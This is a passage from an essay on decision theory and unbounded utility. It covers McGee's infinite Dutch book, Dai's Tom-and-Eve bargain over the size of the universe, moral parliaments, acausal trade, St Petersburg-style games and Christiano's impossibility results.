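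Consistent planning doesn't help here, because under every plan this agent would follow, it dies before spending its resources. More generally, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) found in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* that Strotz's approach may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) challenges the claim that a decision rule is blameless if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves. He argues that the claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. But even if Eve's choices are rational, anyone entrusting resources to an agent like her has good reason to check first whether it can bind itself.

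### McGee's argument for a ceiling

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee used an infinite series of bets to argue that rational agents must have bounded utility. The bets form a Dutch book, meaning that each looks favourable but together they guarantee a loss. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives a version with a fair coin, in which each pound stands for one unit of utility.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected value |
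|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 if the first toss is heads | £3 if the first toss is tails | £1 |
| 2 | £4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 | £12 if it comes on toss 2 | £1 |
| 3 | £12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 | £32 if it comes on toss 3 | £1 |
| 4 | £32 if the first tails comes on toss 3 | £80 if it comes on toss 4 | £1 |

The series never ends. Each bet is worth £1 in expectation, so the agent wants every one. But if it accepts them all, it loses £1 however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, the agent loses £1 on bet 1, wins £32 on bet 3 and loses £32 on bet 4. The stakes grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent whose utility is bounded above and below. McGee concluded that with infinitely many bets and unbounded utility, "no rational plan of action is available".

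Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an agent can regard each bet as favourable without regarding the whole infinite set as favourable, just as Eve can want each piece of apple without wanting them all. They also doubt that unbounded utility causes the problem. One could divide the bets among infinitely many people so that nobody risks more than a pound. Each person would then have a favourable bet, even with bounded utility, but the group would still be certain to lose. A single agent with bounded utility, however, still avoids McGee's bets.

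Lopez-Wild attributes the problem to the size of the stakes. The first n bets are worth £n in expectation, but the whole series is worth −£1. This mismatch can't arise if the agent's running total always stays within a fixed limit. Bounded utility would impose such a limit, but so would betting against a bookmaker with a finite amount of money. McGee's argument therefore gives an agent a reason to want bounded utility only if it might face someone who can pay out without limit.

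Yudkowsky proposes accepting a large finite number of the bets, such as the first 3^^^3. He compares McGee's problem to an offer of any sum of money you name. There is no best sum to ask for, but it would be silly to ask for nothing. Krishnaswami defended McGee by arguing that choosing by expected utility is supposed to produce a good overall result, and here it produces a certain loss. His objection has force when the bets come one at a time, because the bet after the 3^^^3rd is worth £1 like the others, and an agent that can't commit to stopping will accept that one too.

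Yudkowsky says that an agent that stopped at 3^^^3 bets would "do pretty well", but this is true only in expectation. An agent that accepts the first n bets wins (n + 1) × 2ⁿ − 1 pounds if the first tails comes on toss n, and loses £1 otherwise. If it accepts 100 bets, its chance of winning anything is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Stopping at a finite number gives the agent a long shot instead of a certain loss.

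## Bargains between values made before the size of the universe is known

An agent with one fixed utility function keeps to its plan when it learns how large the universe is. But many agents have several values that they have never combined into a single function. A person may care about both the far future and their own comfort, or may be unsure which of several moral theories is true. If such a person divides their resources between these values only after learning the size of the universe, the result can be worse by the standard of every one of them than a bargain made beforehand.

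### Tom and Eve

Wei Dai described the problem in 2014 with a story about two people. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future than about later years. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ computational operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3. Dai made these numbers up for convenience.

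Tom and Eve agree on a deal. If the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. At even odds, Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom accepts because he wants to use his money to make a good long-term future more likely, and a good future in the large universe would contain vastly more welfare. The deal benefits him as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one.

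### What each side gains

Suppose that there are 100 points of resources in either universe, that Tom and Eve each start with half, and that the two universes are equally likely. Tom values a point at 1 in the small universe and 10⁶ in the large one. Eve values a point at 1 in both. If they keep their halves, their expected utilities are

- Tom: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 × 10⁶ = 25,000,025
- Eve: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50

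Now suppose Tom gives up all 50 of his points in the small universe in return for 10 of Eve's in the large one.

- Tom: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 60 × 10⁶ = 30,000,000
- Eve: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

Before they know the size of the universe, Tom and Eve are both better off with the deal than with a rule that gives each of them half in whichever universe they find (the deal is an ex ante Pareto improvement). One of them will still regret it once they learn the size, because Tom gets nothing in the small universe, where he could have had 50 points, and Eve gets only 40 in the large one.

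Other amounts would also work. Tom gains if he receives more than 0.00005 points in the large universe, and Eve gains if she gives up fewer than 50. The two sizes don't have to be equally likely either. If Eve gives Tom 10 points in the large universe, both gain whenever the probability of a large universe is between about 1 in 200,000 and 83%.

Equal shares do badly because they imply different exchange rates between the two values in different universes. Suppose a plan maximises a × (Tom's expected utility) + b × (Eve's expected utility). In the small universe, an equal split can be best only if a = b. In the large one, it can be best only if b is a million times a. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions. An agent that splits its resources equally in each universe is therefore changing its weights when it learns which universe it is in, much like the agent in the previous section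 that rescaled its utilities. An agent that fixes its weights in advance avoids the loss.

The bargain depends on Tom valuing a point much more in the large universe. Some people who care about the far future might not, for example if they care about how densely the universe is filled with good lives. Dai thought that over 80% of the part of him that cares about wasted cosmic resources would value a universe capable of 10^(10^120) operations at least 100 times as highly as one capable of 10¹²⁰. Someone who debated the point with him put the share at 50% or 60%.

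### The moral parliament

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person who is unsure about ethics could imagine a parliament of moral theories, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

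Newberry and Ord favour a voting rule under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A majority then cannot ignore a minority, so even a small group of delegates can trade its votes on one motion for votes on another, or agree on a compromise.

Dai noticed that these delegates would make the same deal as Tom and Eve. Before anyone knew the size of the universe, the delegates who cared about vast futures would have traded away their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Our universe now seems to be small, so those delegates should have no votes left, and the person should stop caring about the value our universe could hold, which is vast but tiny compared with what a large universe could hold. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates this as reasoning that might appeal to a total utilitarian, or to the utilitarian part of someone who is morally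 uncertain.

Dai didn't find the conclusion easy to accept, because he still seemed to care about wasted cosmic resources even when he imagined being certain that the universe was small. A reader suggested that the moral parliament might be a bad model of how people think or should think. Dai agreed that the argument made him more sceptical of the model, but he pointed out that the difficulty is hard to avoid. A method that allows trades leads to his conclusion, while one that forbids them will sometimes choose an option even though every theory the person takes seriously ranks another option at least as high.

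The delegates could also make bargains that depend on facts other than the size of the universe. Suppose one theory values only whether each person keeps certain moral rules, and another values total welfare. Some people affect total welfare far more than others. If those effects follow a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the least influential 75% of people account for only 37% of the total effect. Before a person knows how influential they will be, the delegates might agree that the person will follow the first theory if they are in that 75% and the second otherwise. Ordinary people would then keep their promises, while leaders would break theirs whenever doing so increased total welfare. This bargain is an improvement by both theories' standards, but many people would think that keeping the rules matters most for leaders.

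### Acting on a deal that nobody made

Most people never made such a bargain between their values. They first thought about the matter after reading that the universe was probably small, which leaves open whether they should act as if they had made the bargain beforehand.

Updateless reasoning implies that they should. An agent that reasons this way goes through three steps.

1. It lists its possible policies, or plans for responding to whatever evidence arrives.
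2. It calculates the expected utility of each policy, using the probabilities it had before the evidence arrived.
3. It does what the best policy prescribes for the evidence it now has, even if the action looks pointless given that evidence.

Once Tom's delegates have learned that the universe is small, ordinary reasoning favors keeping their 50 points, because they will never get anything in return. Updateless reasoning favors handing the points over, because it evaluates whole policies. Handing over the points in the small universe and collecting 10 in the large one was worth 30,000,000 to Tom's delegates. Refusing was worth 25,000,025, because Eve's delegates would have foreseen the refusal and given them nothing in the large universe.

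Updateless reasoning usually makes no difference to an agent with one fixed utility function, because such an agent wants to keep to its best plan anyway. It matters here because the delegates have separate aims, and one group has to make concessions in return for benefits it would have received only in a universe that doesn't exist.

When a reader asked Dai for the argument against following updateless reasoning, he knew of no specific one. But he found its conclusion counterintuitive, thought updateless decision theory might be wrong in general, and said that nobody really knows what it implies for humans. The theory's mathematics was also incomplete, because nobody had a satisfactory account of how to be uncertain about the logical consequences of what one already knows.

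He also wondered whether there is any fact about how a person should handle moral uncertainty. If "should" means what an ideal version of the person would advise, that version would presumably have worked out the right morality and would tell them to follow it. He compared the question to asking how to make decisions without understanding basic decision theory. A reader replied that the second question has an answer, which is to follow rules of thumb from people who understand decision theory and are on your side.

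Another objection is that one side may be unable to keep its part of the bargain. A person who discovered that the universe was vast might want to devote almost everything to the far future, but people who make huge sacrifices often become less productive for years. If Eve's side of a person can't give up another 10 points in the large universe without ruining the person's work, Tom's side would get nothing in return for its 50 points in the small universe, so it has no reason to give them up. The objection seems strong for someone who already gives as much as they can bear, but weak for someone who gives very little.

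### Whether ordinary updating is enough

The same reader doubted that anyone needs imaginary deals. A philanthropist who is uncertain about the size of the universe might plan to give half her money to causes with near-term benefits and half to the far future, because she thinks this is the best split given what she knows. She will give more to far-future projects if she learns that the universe is vast, because they will then look more valuable, and less if she learns that it is small. She changes her giving in the same direction as the deal would, without negotiating with her past self.

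In the example, updating can account for the whole effect. Suppose the philanthropist has logarithmic returns on both kinds of spending, and that far-future spending matters a million times more in the large universe. Before she knows which universe she is in, a given amount of it counts on average for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10⁶ = 500,000.5 times what it counts for in the small one. If an even split is best at that point, she must give near-term spending 500,000.5 times the weight that far-future spending has in the small universe. With those weights held fixed, she will devote these shares to the far future:

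| What she knows | Weight on near-term spending | Weight on far-future spending | Share for the far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of either size | 500,000.5 | 500,000.5 | 50% |
| The universe is small | 500,000.5 | 1 | 0.0002% |
| The universe is large | 500,000.5 | 1,000,000 | 67% |

So the reader is right about a philanthropist who chose the even split by comparing the stakes. But in a moral parliament, an even split of seats means that the person finds two theories equally plausible. Learning the size of the universe is not evidence about which moral theory is true, so ordinary updating leaves the seats at 50 each, and the side favoring the far future keeps half the votes even if the universe turns out to be small. Dai's puzzle applies to people whose weights come from their credences in moral theories.

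### When the parliament meets

Anyone who accepts the deal must still say when the delegates should make it. Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as already in session whenever the person faces a decision, with the options and credences given. If the parliament first meets after astronomers have measured the universe, the delegates can't make a bargain that depends on uncertainty about its size.

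A commenter on Dai's argument said that if the parliament meets afresh for each decision, it can't make trades between decisions, and a method that allows such trades may be better according to every theory. A parliament that meets once and settles everything, the commenter added, is much harder to use and has to allow for changes of mind about ethics. For example, a person might give Tom's theory 50% credence when the delegates make the deal and 90% after another ten years of reading philosophy. The commenter suggested that the delegates could bargain over plans that cover every way the credences might change, weighted by their probabilities, but admitted that this would be messy.

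Another commenter argued that a parliament should avoid permanent transfers and make deals that depend on what people later discover. But Tom's delegates might trade away that flexibility too. Eve's delegates always want Tom's to have less power, and Tom's care much more about power in a large universe than in a small one. Both groups could therefore support a deal that leaves Tom's delegates with no say once the universe looks small. If the astronomers later found that the universe was large after all, Tom's delegates would have no power left to use.

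Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss an objection by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt that has the same source. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. On the common-sense theory, killing the one is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better.

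If representatives of the two theories bargain over both choices together, each gives way on the choice it cares less about, so Jenny lets the two people die and funds work on extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to offer the other, and she may end up killing someone and supporting the homeless. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any limit on what a single bargain covers is arbitrary, but that a bargain over everything the person will ever do is impractical.

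Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her actions at once, but nobody can decide today what they will do in every situation for the rest of their life. By this rule, someone who is still unsure how large the universe is can make Dai's deal, since "give everything to Eve's causes if it is small" is a simple plan. The rule doesn't support the deal that a person might have made before they ever thought about the question. This limit seems reasonable, though Dai's argument that the earlier deal would have been better according to every theory still stands.

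### How recklessness spreads from one theory to the whole agent

One way to fix the weights is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. For each option, the agent multiplies the value each theory assigns to it by the agent's credence in that theory, then adds the results. It chooses the option with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that theories with very high stakes can then determine everything the agent does, even if it gives them little credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor who is almost certain that the best use of her money is to save a child from malaria. She also gives a tiny credence to a religion according to which the money could instead save a soul from eternal damnation, and that may be enough to decide where the money goes.

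Beckstead and Thomas's argument from Harsanyi's theorem leads to a similar conclusion, because a single theory with no upper limit on value makes the whole weighted sum unbounded, however small its weight. Their proof doesn't require a way to compare how much is at stake in different theories.

Beckstead and Thomas note that the requirement to respect any ranking that all the theories share is most plausible when the probabilities of the outcomes are the same whichever theory is true. They add that the theories might cancel each other out in some unusual cases. If one theory counts each extra life as good and another counts it as equally bad, the weighted sum could stay the same as lives are added. They suggest that the result could be a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty, which some philosophers already do. Brian Weatherson, for example, could deny that there are any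 interesting rules about what a person should prefer when unsure which theory is true.

Others say the person should follow only the theory they find most credible. This prevents theories with low credence from making the person reckless, but the result can depend on how finely one divides the theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread equally over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so this person must act as an egoist, even when they are 90% sure that doing so is wrong.

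Bargaining gives a different result from adding up utilities. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares alone or make contracts with each other. For example, one theory might favour spending on fertility treatment and another on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets are better than nothing according to both theories, so their representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

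To choose among possible contracts, they use a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a contract. If Tom gives up his 50 points in the small universe for x points in the large one, the product is

(0.5 × 10⁶ × x − 25) × (25 − 0.5 × x)

The first factor is Tom's gain and the second is Eve's. Their product is zero at x = 0.00005 and x = 50, and it peaks halfway between, at about 25. Tom therefore ends up with 75 points in the large universe and Eve with 25, so the earlier example, in which Eve gave up only 10 points, was a good deal for her.

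If Tom's value for a point in the large universe rises from 10⁶ to 3^^^3, x is still about 25, so Eve keeps her 25 points however high the stakes are for Tom. This is an advantage over a weighted sum with equal weights, which would give Tom all 100 points.

This doesn't contradict Beckstead and Thomas's result, because the Nash solution changes the weights from one bargain to another. It in effect counts a unit of Tom's utility as one millionth of a unit of Eve's when the stakes are 10⁶, and as one part in 3^^^3 when the stakes are 3^^^3. Suppose the agent settles on the first weight and later discovers a possible universe in which Tom values a point at 10¹². If it keeps the old weight, each of Tom's points there counts a million times as much as one of Eve's, and Tom gets everything. If it bargains again, Eve can protect her share, but the agent has changed its weights and may lose the gains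 from bargaining in advance. An agent cannot keep one set of weights permanently and also prevent a theory with unlimited stakes from taking everything.

The agent could include the third universe in the original bargain, but this has a strange effect on the others. If all three sizes are equally likely, the Nash solution divides the points as follows.

| Universe | Tom's value per point | Tom's share with two possible universes | Tom's share with three |
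|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 10⁶ | 75 | 0 |
| Huge | 10¹² | not considered | 100 |

Tom's representative sells everything in the first two universes to buy all of the third. His influence in the large universe therefore depends on whether the agent once thought a huge one was possible. Those who care about size concentrate their influence in the largest universe the agent takes seriously, and have little or none anywhere else. If that universe were infinite, it would be unclear even which way they would trade. They might sell everything else to control it, or decide that adding to an infinite total achieves nothing and sell their influence there.

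### Settling the bargain on evidence

Nobody will ever be certain that the universe is small, so a workable deal has to depend on evidence, such as the result of an astronomical survey. Suppose the survey is equally likely to report "small" or "large", that a report of "large" is always right, and that a report of "small" leaves some chance q that the universe is large after all. Tom should still give up 50 points after "small" for 10 after "large" if

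10 × 10⁶ > 50 × ((1 − q) + q × 10⁶)

This holds for any q up to just under 20%, and the threshold stays about the same if 3^^^3 replaces 10⁶. Tom would give up points that have enormous expected value for him because each point he receives is worth more than five times as much to him as each point he gives up.

A bargain can therefore stop an agent from spending its resources on a remote possibility that ordinary updating would not rule out. If a "small" report has a 1% chance of being wrong, each of Tom's points is still worth about 10,000 to him after the report. An agent that weighted Tom's and Eve's utilities equally would still spend everything on his projects, but after the deal it spends everything on Eve's.

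The two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a report and who decides. People who write financial contracts about future events often pay lawyers and auditors to avoid such disputes. Tom and Eve might agree to set aside some of their resources for physics research before either collects, but if the result went against Tom, he would have an obvious motive to ask for another survey.

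### Trade between universes

Some people expect similar bargains between agents in different universes. Suppose a unit of resources can produce ten diamonds or one widget in universe A, and ten widgets or one diamond in universe B. An agent in A wants widgets to exist, an agent in B wants diamonds to exist, and neither cares where. If each makes what the other wants, each gets ten of what it wants per unit of resources instead of one. The gains could be enormous if there are many universes with very different physical laws.

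No messages or goods can pass between the universes, so each agent would have to work out what the other values and whether it will cooperate, perhaps by simulating it. The agents might also bargain as if they did not yet know which universes existed or which values they had, and agree to give each preference more power in the futures where more is at stake for it. This is Tom and Eve's deal with many more parties. For instance, a preference would get more power where extra resources would be unusually useful for satisfying it, and less where it was already nearly satisfied.

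The most obvious objection is that trade on Earth works because people move goods to where others want them, while an agent in A gains nothing from widgets in B unless it cares about what exists in places it can never reach. Defenders accept this, but say that they do care about such places and expect many others to. Eve cares only about herself, so she could not join such a deal.

Critics also point out that whatever happens in other universes is already fixed. An agent that makes diamonds instead of widgets gives up something it values and cannot cause anyone elsewhere to give it anything in return. Defenders reply with the case of a game between two near-perfect copies. If the copies reason in the same way, each can expect the other to cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself, although neither causes the other's choice. An agent in another universe also cannot wait for its partner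 to deliver and then cheat, because it never sees the delivery. This reply has some force for close copies, but it gets weaker as the agents become less alike, and the gains from trade are largest between agents in very different universes.

In the online discussion *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, one contributor doubts that there is any objective way to assign probabilities to universes that exist only as mathematical structures, and is not convinced we should care about them. Another replies that agents that cannot cooperate without causal contact lose out to those that can, and cites the success of nations and corporations that cooperate internally to some degree. But a nation's members interact all the time, and rival nations compete for the same territory. Universes with no causal contact do not compete, so this kind of selection cannot operate between them.

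If this kind of trade worked, it would undermine the conclusion that people who care about vast futures should lose interest in a small universe. Someone who wants to influence universes with room for 3^^^3 lives could trade resources here for influence there, just as a baker who dislikes bread still has reason to bake it to sell. How hard they should work to control resources here would depend on what others would give in exchange, and hardly at all on how much they value our universe themselves. Dai accepts that trade between universes is possible, but doesn't think it is much more likely to work than his other proposals, which include escaping from a simulation.

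## When expected utility gives no answer

Every calculation so far has involved only a few outcomes, so their probability-weighted utilities always had a sum. An agent that is unsure how large the universe is may have to consider infinitely many outcomes, and that sum may not exist, even if every outcome has a finite utility. The agent then can't rank its options by expected utility.

### Checking whether the sum exists

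We can check whether an option has an expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability, then adding the results for good outcomes and bad outcomes separately.

- If both totals are finite, the expected utility exists and is their sum.
- If only one total is infinite, the expected utility is plus or minus infinity.
- If both are infinite, the expected utility is undefined, because the result depends on the order in which one adds the terms.

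Whether expected utility is finite depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how fast the utilities grow. Suppose the nth outcome on an endless list has a utility of 2ⁿ. If its probability is 2/3ⁿ, multiplying each utility by its probability gives 4/3, 8/9, 16/27 and so on, which add up to 4. If its probability is 1/2ⁿ, each product is 1 and the total is infinite.

Expected utility always exists if utility has an upper and a lower bound. An agent whose utility lies between −3^^^3 and 3^^^3 therefore avoids every problem below, although it still takes long shots.

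### The St Petersburg game

The list with probabilities of 1/2ⁿ is the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli credited to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 if it happens on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

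which is infinite, although the player wins 4 units or less three times out of four.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that the game has no fair price. A version that pays nothing after the first n tosses is worth n units. The full game is better than this for every n, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But a sure outcome worth more than every finite amount, as true love might be, would be better than the game, because the game always pays a finite prize. So no sure outcome is as good as the game, and measuring utility with new kinds of infinite number doesn't help.

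Diminishing returns to money don't solve the problem either. If the prizes are in dollars and the player's utility is the base-2 logarithm of the dollars won, the game is worth only 2 units of utility. But prizes of 2^(2ⁿ) dollars have utilities of 2ⁿ, so the expected utility diverges again.

### How a remote possibility affects every option

Even an agent that is never offered the game can be unable to rank its options by expected utility. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that, whatever it does, some powerful being will one day run a St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. This adds 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × ∞ = ∞ to the expected utility of every option, so buying bednets has the same infinite expected utility as burning the money. If the agent also gives some probability to a game whose prizes are lives of suffering, the expected utility of every option is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

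The agent can't sensibly treat all infinite values as equal. In Christiano's example, an agent that did so would see a 1% chance of playing the game and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture as no worse than the same gamble with the probabilities switched.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that anyone who offers the game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. If the bank holds a trillion dollars, a ticket with prizes of 2ⁿ dollars is worth only about $41 to someone who values every dollar equally. But Goodsell points out that the expected utility can be infinite even if the bank is unreliable. If the prize for n tosses is 4ⁿ and the bank has only a 1/2ⁿ chance of paying it, each term in the sum is still 1/2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 1. Jeffrey would need a reason to think that the chance of payment falls faster than this.

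### Christiano's proof

An agent might be able to rank these options by some method other than expected utility. In 2022 Christiano proved that no method can satisfy three conditions all at once. The conditions concern an agent's preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). "A < B" means that the agent prefers B to A.

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never has both A < B and B < A.
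- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless sequence of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, … such that the agent always prefers an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁ to getting Xₙ for certain. Roughly, each outcome after X₁ is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀.
- **Dominance.** Suppose two mixtures combine lotteries with the same probabilities, and the agent prefers each lottery in the second mixture to the matching lottery in the first. Then it prefers the second mixture, even if there are infinitely many lotteries in each.

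Consider the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + ¹⁄₁₆X₃ + …

and replace each outcome Xₙ with an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁:

L′ = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

The agent prefers every replacement to the original, so by dominance L < L′. In L′, the probability of X₀ is ¼ + ⅛ + ¹⁄₁₆ + … = ½, the probability of X₁ is ¼, that of X₂ is ⅛, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L′ and L are the same lottery. The agent therefore prefers L to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

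The proof never adds up utilities. It rearranges only probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the total. This answers one reader's objection that rearranging an infinite series can change its total, as it does for some series.

The proof doesn't assume that preferences are transitive or that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries. It also works if each outcome is only slightly better than the one before, so it is closely related to Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma.

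### Adding arbitrarily bad outcomes

An agent could avoid the contradiction by giving up dominance, for example by having no preference between any two infinitely good lotteries, but Christiano's second result shows that this is not enough if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. The result replaces dominance with the weaker condition that a mixture is better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is better, and worse if every part is worse.

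For example, suppose a lottery saves 1 life with probability ½, loses 3 with probability ¼, saves 9 with probability ⅛, loses 27 with probability ¹⁄₁₆, and so on.

We can first pair each gain with the loss that follows it. In every pair the gain is twice as likely as the loss, so if the outcome falls in the first pair, the expected value is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 3 = −⅓ of a life. For the next two pairs it is −3 and −27 lives. Every pair is worse than doing nothing, so the lottery is too.

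We can also set the first outcome aside and pair each loss with the gain that follows it. The first outcome saves a life. The first pair is worth −⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 9 = 1 life, and the next two are worth 9 and 81. Every part is better than doing nothing, so the lottery is too, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that it is worse.

A variant requires only that the agent be indifferent to pairs worth nothing. Suppose the lottery saves 1 life, loses 2, saves 4, loses 8, and so on. The first way of pairing the outcomes makes every pair worth nothing. The second leaves a half chance of saving a life, followed by pairs worth nothing. The agent should therefore be indifferent to the lottery under the first pairing and want it under the second.

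An agent that gives up the weaker condition must accept that a lottery made entirely of improvements may not itself be an improvement. Christiano thought this so drastic that someone committed to unbounded utility should instead stop representing uncertainty with probabilities. He later became more sympathetic to giving up the condition, though he still found it jarring.

### Which assumption to reject

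Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the trouble comes from a mismatch between utilities and probabilities. On his view, an agent may have unbounded utility as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for its expected utilities to exist. Such an agent can still do most of what decision theory requires. If two lotteries have finite expected utilities, so does any mixture of them, and both expected utilities stay finite after the agent learns something to which it had given a positive probability. The standard argument for expected utility uses only mixtures of finitely many lotteries, and L is not such a mixture.

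*Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) supports this reply mathematically. It extends the classical derivations of expected utility to unbounded utility functions, so that they cover the bell curve and any other distribution with a finite mean.

Nate Soares, Garrabrant's colleague, asked why an agent's beliefs should allow infinite mixtures at all. He suggested that the probability that a St Petersburg game can run for n tosses might fall faster, as n grows, than the short description of that hypothesis would imply. Christiano agreed that his proof assumes preferences over every possible probability distribution, and that one could reject this assumption. But he thinks our actual beliefs already lead to divergent expectations, as the game does, at least for the number of happy people. He had tried to work out how valuable faster technological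 progress would be if utility were proportional to population, and could find no sensible way to get coherent answers. Soares said this moved him a little.

De Blanc's theorem supports Christiano for a large class of agents with computable, unbounded utility. When such an agent sums probability times utility over hypotheses, infinitely many terms have an absolute value of at least 1. The terms of a convergent series must shrink to zero, so the agent's expected utility does not converge.

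Christiano, replying to Garrabrant, described a simpler way to see this. A short program could pick a target utility at St Petersburg odds and then search through possible outcomes until it found one at least that good. Solomonoff's prior gives this program a reasonable probability, so the agent already believes it might be in a St Petersburg game. An agent that keeps unbounded utility in Garrabrant's way must therefore give some hypotheses much lower probabilities than their simplicity suggests.

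Others would allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which always have finite expected utilities. Christiano objects that there seem to be infinitely many ways the universe could be. Limiting each decision to finitely many outcomes does not help if a person might face infinitely many decisions, because the person's parents would have faced an infinite mixture of all those outcomes when deciding how to raise them.

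Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and gives up a form of dominance. In his example, two St Petersburg games use the same endless series of coin tosses, but the second game ignores the first toss. Both games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good. But suppose the agent learns that the second game pays 2ⁿ. The first game then pays 2 if the first toss landed heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it landed tails, for an average of 2ⁿ + 1. The first game is better by one unit whatever n is, so it seems better overall.

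The last step uses the countable sure-thing principle, under which one option is better than another before the evidence arrives if it is better given each of infinitely many possible pieces of evidence. Goodsell rejects this principle but keeps the version for finitely many pieces of evidence. He also keeps a complete and transitive ranking, and stochastic dominance, under which moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones is always an improvement. He proves that his axioms are consistent. But his utilities have no upper or lower bound, so by Christiano's second result his theory must also violate the weaker dominance condition.

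### Paying to swap tickets

An agent that rejects the countable sure-thing principle can choose inconsistently over time. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds ticket A in a St Petersburg game. A seller will tell her what A pays and then offer to swap it for ticket B, in a separate St Petersburg game, for $100. Suppose A pays $16. Ticket B is still unresolved, so it is worth more to Lin than any finite sum, even after she pays the $100. She would make the swap whatever A paid. Yet before she heard the result, she thought the tickets equally good and would not have paid anything to swap them.

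The seller can then reveal B's prize and offer a third ticket. After 1,000 rounds Lin has paid $100,000, and she won't keep a prize as long as the offers continue. She would even pay $100 to swap a known prize for a 1% chance of a new ticket.

If Lin foresees the first swap, she will pay the seller $50 to go away without telling her anything. She expects that listening would leave her with B minus $100, which she ranks below A minus $50. But she could have listened for free and kept A, which would have left her $50 better off for certain.

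An agent with finite expected utilities sticks to its best plan, but Lin does not, even though she makes only two choices. Her problem also differs from Eve's in Satan's Apple, where Eve has no best combination of pieces to choose. Lin has a plan that is certain to turn out better than paying the seller, and no other plan is certain to turn out better than that one.

Lin could resolve at the start to keep A and stick to that whatever she hears. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because she would follow decision theory in one choice and ignore it in all the others. One could also deny that rationality constrains how choices at different times fit together. But this undermines the same argument for the ordinary sure-thing principle, which most decision theorists accept. Russell and Isaacs seem right that the infinite case should not be treated as an exception.

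The pump works only if the seller could pay any prize. If the seller had only a trillion dollars, ticket B would be worth about $41, and Lin would never pay $100 for it. The more serious worry is that, for an agent with unbounded utility, the future may already be something like a St Petersburg ticket.

### Whether the value of the future has an expectation

Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that this may be so for anyone who adds up the value of all lives, whenever they occur. He starts with the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability ½, −2 with probability ¼, 8/3 with probability ⅛, −4 with probability ¹⁄₁₆, and so on. Its terms are

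1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

which come to about 0.69 in this order. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives about 1.04, and other orders give any total one likes. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes some chance of it.

Wilkinson uses a model of the distant future to argue that our own options are like this. He doesn't rely on the mere possibility that someone will play the Pasadena game, since we may know that nobody ever will. In the model, life spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and each cluster may die out or found new ones. The average year of life in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad. Wilkinson then uses a simplified distribution with the same kind of tails, which he calls the Aquila game. The chance that the total value exceeds N falls only in proportion to 1/√N, so the total is a tenth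 as likely to exceed 100N as to exceed N. Weighted by probability, the good outcomes add up to infinity and the bad ones to negative infinity, so the game has no expected value.

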